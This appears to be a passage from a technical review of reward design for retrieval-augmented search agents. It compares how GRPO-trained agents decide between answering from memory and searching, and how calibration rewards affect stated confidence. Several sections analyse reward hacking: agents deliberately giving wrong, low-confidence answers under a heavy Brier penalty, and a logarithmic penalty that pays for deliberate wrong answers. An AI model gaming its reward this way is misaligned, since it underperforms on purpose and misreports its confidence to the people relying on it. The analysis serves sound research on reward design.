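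| IKEA, bonus 0.6 | 79% | 45% | 20% |
| AdaSearch | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If searches succeed only 20% of the time, an agent trained with IKEA's reward does best to answer from memory even when its chance of being right is only *p* = 0.25. This is sensible if only accuracy matters, because it would be wrong more often if it searched. But someone who sees the agent answer without searching can't conclude that it probably knows the answer.

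AdaSearch's fixed threshold comes closer to that meaning but sacrifices some accuracy. For example, if the agent is right 60% of the time from memory and 90% of the time when it searches, AdaSearch still rewards it for relying on memory.

In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) prove the general form of this comparison for rewards that multiply correctness by a search penalty. The best possible agent answers from memory if and only if its expected accuracy from memory exceeds the highest expected reward from searching. A harsher penalty therefore lowers the confidence an agent needs to answer from memory. The strictest penalty in the paper gives nothing to a rollout that searched if any rollout in the group answered correctly from memory. If four other rollouts answer from memory and searches succeed 90% of the time, answering from memory earns more than searching whenever *p*, the accuracy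 from memory, is above about 26%.

### Why a deduction of 0.05 has a large effect

These thresholds apply to average rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages, which it rescales separately for each question. When every rollout on a question is correct, a deduction of 0.05 can therefore affect training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, as in the IKEA example.

Rescaling also changes how much each question counts relative to the others. The table shows four hypothetical questions, each with five rollouts that answer from memory and five that search once. The last two columns give the average for memory minus the average for searching.

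| Question | Right from memory | Right after searching | Difference in reward | Difference in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | +0.05 | +2.0 |
| Mostly known | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | −0.15 | −0.5 |
| Unknown but easy to find | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | −0.95 | −2.0 |
| Unknown and not found | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

Measured by reward, one mostly known question counts as much as nearly three well-known ones, but rescaling reverses this, so that one well-known question counts as much as nearly four mostly known ones. An agent that could tell the two kinds of question apart would learn the right behaviour for each. But every update changes the same weights, so an agent that can't reliably tell them apart will learn to skip searches on well-known questions and do the same on mostly known ones. On questions where every attempt fails, IKEA's consolation reward can correct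 this habit, but Naive Shaping has no similar reward.

Lin and colleagues' results fit this account. Raising Naive Shaping's penalty fivefold reduced searches only slightly, and the share of correct answers among those given without searching stayed at about 36%. On a question where every rollout is correct, the original and the larger penalty produce identical advantages.

Rewards for refusing to answer provide a stronger example. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with GRPO, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for a refusal. With no reward for refusing, an agent trained from scratch answered 49.3% of questions correctly and refused 1.7%. With a reward of 0.05, it refused 99.9% and answered none correctly. On average, refusing earns more reward than trying only if the chance of success is below 5%, so this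 agent gave up a great deal of reward.

Normalisation can explain the collapse. If nine rollouts are wrong and one refuses, the refusal gets an advantage of +3, the same as a correct answer would have received in its place, and early in training many groups contain no correct answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that writing a refusal is also easier than carrying out several searches. They did not train without normalisation, so it is unclear how much it contributed. An agent first trained on 5,000 examples from a stronger model did not collapse, and it refused only 23.9% of questions even with a refusal reward of 0.2.

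Small penalties do not always push agents towards memory. Gul and colleagues trained agents with the reward from OTC, which is about 10% lower for one search if another rollout was right without searching. On NQ, these agents still averaged 1.0 searches per question, even when they had first been trained on examples with zero, one and two searches. Only harsher penalties brought the average down to about 0.64.

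The training questions may account for the difference. A memory-only agent gets about 26% of NQ right, so most groups in Gul and colleagues' training would have favoured searching. In Lin and colleagues' training set, half the questions were easy for the model. If an agent can't tell easy questions from hard ones well, it will tend to learn the behaviour that suits the more common kind.

R1-Searcher++ is less exposed to this effect because Song and colleagues normalise rewards over the whole batch. In a batch with a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, rewards of 1.0 and 0.95 become advantages of +1.0 and +0.9. The difference stays small, and the unnecessary search is still reinforced. If every rollout on a question is wrong, each gets an advantage of −1.0, so training discourages guessing from memory on that question. The bonus for the fewest searches can still encourage guessing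 on other questions.

### How often unsearched answers are right

Lin and colleagues' tests show how agents behave after training. Precision is again the share of answers given without searching that were right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that the agent answered from memory. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the agent relies on memory when its memory is right and how often it searches when its memory is wrong. All figures are percentages.

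| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B: precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Shaping | 36.1 | 76.8 | 69.7 | 41.4 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Decision Shaping | 42.0 | 70.3 | 74.0 | 52.1 | 60.5 | 73.5 |
| IKEA | 45.0 | 53.4 | 70.3 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 73.7 |
| AdaSearch | 45.1 | 68.8 | 76.3 | 53.0 | 71.4 | 76.9 |

An agent that always answers from memory is right 23.1% of the time on Qwen and 29.6% on Llama. All four agents are right clearly more often than that when they skip the search, so they have learned something about which questions they know. Balanced accuracy supports this and, unlike search-decision F1, doesn't favor agents that lean towards memory, since always searching and never searching both score 50.

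On Qwen, every agent gets more than half of its unsearched answers wrong, and on Llama the best agent gets only 53% of them right. Exact match rejects some correct answers, so true accuracy is somewhat higher, but it is still far below what one would expect of an agent that skips a search because it knows the answer.

An agent can be fairly good at telling known from unknown questions and still be wrong on most of the questions it answers from memory, because unknown questions are much more common. Suppose an agent knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions and decides correctly whether to search on 75% of the known questions and 75% of the unknown ones. It then answers 15 known questions and 20 unknown ones from memory. Its balanced accuracy is 75%, but only 15 of those 35 answers (43%) are right.

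If the same agent knew the answers to half the questions, 75% of the answers it gave without searching would be right. Lin and colleagues' training set had about this mix, but their test questions were much harder to answer from memory. Training on an even mix teaches the agent to expect to know the answer half the time, so some of its overconfidence may come from the move to harder questions.

The agent trained with Naive Shaping earned less under that reward than Search-R1 would have. Search-R1 answered 38.1% of the test questions correctly and averaged 1.64 searches, which would earn about 0.35 per question under Naive Shaping. The Naive Shaping agent answered 33.2% correctly, so it earned at most 0.33. It would have earned more on average by searching every time, so the reward's thresholds can't explain why it searched so little. The training mix and GRPO's normalisation are better explanations.

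AdaSearch's results with stricter labels also point to something other than the incentive.

| Solve rate needed for "yes" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.5% | 69.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 68.8% |
| 0.7 | 48.9% | 59.6% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 41.0% |

An agent that had learned the 0.9 threshold perfectly would be right on about 90% of the answers it gave without searching, or slightly less by exact match. The trained agent was right on 56%. The incentive was strict enough, but the model could not identify which questions met the threshold. A training reward can only help if the model has some internal signal that distinguishes true memories from false ones.

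### Questions that nobody can answer

Lin and colleagues also tested the Qwen agents on questions that have no known answer, taken from CoCoNot, a benchmark of requests that models should not simply fulfil. They counted a decision as correct if the agent searched.

| Agent | Searched |
|---|---|
| Naive Shaping | 43.3% |
| Decision Shaping | 83.6% |
| IKEA | 97.0% |
| Search-R1 | 98.5% |
| AdaSearch | 100% |

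Both *p* and *q* are zero on these questions. Naive Shaping gives 0 to a wrong answer whether or not the agent searched, so it favors neither choice. The three other rewards for selective searching all give some reward for searching, or for deciding to search, when the model doesn't know the answer. Agents trained with these three searched at least 83.6% of the time, even though their training data contained ordinary questions with reference answers.

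This is good evidence that a reward needs to treat under-search as a separate error, but weaker evidence of calibration. Search-R1 does almost perfectly by searching for everything, and an agent that recognised the question as unanswerable and said so without searching would be marked wrong. Searching may not lead to a good response either. Some of the models Xie and colleagues tested searched repeatedly for answers that did not exist.

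### When a wrong answer from memory costs nothing

If a search would also have failed, a wrong answer from memory does not lower accuracy and saves a search. Low precision can therefore look worse than it is.

Judging by Lin and colleagues' figures, this defence seems to apply to many of the wrong answers. A Qwen agent can answer about 23 in 100 questions from memory. Naive Shaping's recall of 76.8% means its agent answered about 18 of these without searching. Its precision of 36.1% implies about 49 unsearched answers in all, of which 31 were wrong. But the agent got only about five fewer questions right than Search-R1. By the same calculation, AdaSearch's agent gave about 19 wrong answers from memory and got two fewer questions right than Search-R1.

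These estimates are rough because they multiply averages over benchmarks of very different difficulty. The net loss understates the harm, because a right answer from memory where a search would have misled the agent cancels out a wrong one that a search would have corrected. The two agents may also differ in how well they search. Still, most of the wrong answers from memory were probably on questions that Search-R1 also got wrong.

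Someone could check this by rerunning each question the agent answered without searching, several times, with search required. The results would show which wrong answers from memory a search would usually have corrected. Tang and colleagues already collect this kind of data during training, but use it only to set rewards. Reporting the same comparison on test questions would show how often the agent skipped a search when *q* was well above *p*, and how much accuracy it lost by doing so.

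A search that finds nothing could prompt the agent to admit that it doesn't know, and an agent that answers from memory never gets that warning. But an outcome reward discourages the admission. *EchoSpec* points out that exact match scores a refusal and a wrong answer the same, so any guess with some chance of being right earns more on average than refusing. The released 7B Search-R1 agent refused 5 to 15 percentage points less often than its base model on all seven sets of questions tested.

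Searching can make an agent more confident in a wrong answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B how confident it was in its answers to questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

| Set-up | NQ: average confidence when wrong | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 87.9% | 85.9% |
| Prompted to use search | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained to use search | 94.8% | 96.7% |

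Xuan and colleagues suggest that the model treats having searched as a sign that its answer is right, because a search engine nearly always returns something and rarely shows that an answer is wrong. A Python interpreter, which reports errors, made the model less overconfident on mathematics problems. Making an agent search more would reduce overconfident answers from memory, but could replace some of them with even more confident wrong answers from search results.

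### Why a yes-or-no reward can't teach a probability

Under AdaSearch, "yes" is the best verdict and earns the same reward whether the model's memory is right 60% of the time or 99%. A developer who wants the agent to rely on memory only when it is 95% sure can't use the verdict for this and has to retrain the agent with a different threshold. In IKEA and the other methods, the choice between searching and not searching has the same limitation.

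One way to get a probability from a model is to score its answer at many confidence thresholds at once. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a quiz with a threshold *t*, in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. If the model states a confidence *c*, a training program can count it as answering at every threshold below *c* and abstaining at the rest. The model then does best by stating its true chance of being right, because any other number would make it answer at some thresholds where it should abstain, or abstain at some where it should answer.

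A reward that is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on *c*, so the penalty is smallest when *c* = *p*.

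Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this penalty from the ordinary reward for correctness:

R = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is correct; −c² if it is wrong

Adding up the quiz scores, with a weight of 2(1 − *t*) on each threshold *t*, gives the same reward. A model that states its confidence honestly earns *p*² on average, where *p* is the probability that its answer is right, so it earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

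Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. The deliberate wrong answer earns more whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues show that the Brier penalty avoids this problem only if its weight is no more than 1. They place the plain correctness reward, which gives a model no reason to state one confidence rather than another, at the overconfident end of their range of rewards.

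### Calibration rewards for search agents

Damani and colleagues first tested their reward without a search engine. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions from HotpotQA with eight paragraphs each, and left out some or all of the relevant paragraphs for two thirds of the questions. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

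Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier penalty reduced the error to 0.03, with accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with the combined one. The untrained model's error on those sets was 0.40, so training on correctness alone had made calibration slightly worse. An error of 0.21 is still large, but some of the improvement from the combined reward clearly carried over to unfamiliar questions.

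Xuan and colleagues applied the idea to search agents. They compared it with the ordinary Search-R1 reward and with MASH's search penalty. The table gives accuracy and calibration error on NQ.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | Calibration error | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 0.528 | 45.7% | 0.452 |
| Search penalty (MASH) | 43.4% | 0.479 | 36.3% | 0.543 |
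| Brier penalty, weight 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 28.5% | 0.115 |
| Brier penalty, weight 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 44.2% | 0.274 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 45.5% | 0.272 |

The search penalty reduced calibration error a little on one model and increased it on the other. Penalising searches evidently doesn't teach an agent to state how sure it is. It may still teach the agent something about when to search, which this test doesn't measure. When Gul and colleagues removed the search engine and counted each attempted search as "I don't know", their agents' remaining answers were 10% to 20% more accurate than those from prompting or supervised training.

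The full Brier penalty, with a weight of 1, gave the lowest calibration error but nearly halved the 3B model's accuracy. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which the agent limits its penalty by giving a wrong answer with low confidence. In theory, giving up this way is never better than trying, but trying earns little more when success is unlikely. An honest agent with a 20% chance of success earns an average of 0.2² = 0.04 by trying and 0 by giving up. With a weight of one third, trying earns about 0.15, which probably explains why accuracy recovered.

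Xuan and colleagues designed the margin-separated reward to ensure that every correct answer earns more than any wrong one. For a stated confidence *c*, it is

R = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) if the answer is correct; −β₂c² if it is wrong

They credit its results to this separation, but the Brier penalty with a weight of one third also separates correct answers from wrong ones, since a correct answer earns at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the new reward is the Brier reward with a weight of β/(1 + β), multiplied by a constant that GRPO's normalisation removes. The small differences between the last two rows of the table must then come from the choice of weights, the separate format penalty or chance. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the agent no longer earns the highest expected reward by stating its true probability.

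Even the better rewards left the agents' confidence about 30 points away from their accuracy on NQ. These agents also state their confidence only at the end, after any searching, but deciding whether to search requires estimating beforehand how likely an answer from memory is to be right.

AdaSearch's second stage could teach calibration with a small change. The model would state a probability instead of "yes" or "no" and be penalized by the squared difference between that probability and its measured solve rate. Failing on purpose would not help the model, because the solve rate is measured from answers it gave before this stage began. The change would also address a warning in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). If an agent learns to answer and to state its confidence from the same score, it can improve the score by changing what it does, which makes better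 calibration hard to tell apart from better performance. The paper therefore recommends training confidence while the agent's other behaviour stays fixed.

Lin and colleagues did not have the agent state a probability, though they list finer measures of uncertainty as future work. With a stated probability, a developer could decide after training when the agent should search, based on the price of a search and the harm of a wrong answer. It would not help when the model can't distinguish a false memory from a true one, but counting the wrong answers given with high probability would show how often this happens.

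Two agents that search at different times also see different results, so comparing them doesn't by itself show whether such probabilities improve search decisions. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) avoids this problem by recording the agent's answer and confidence at each step of a fixed series of searches. It then applies different stopping rules to the same records, once with the raw confidence and once with a calibrated version. Because the evidence is the same, any difference in accuracy or the amount of searching comes from the confidence and the rule.
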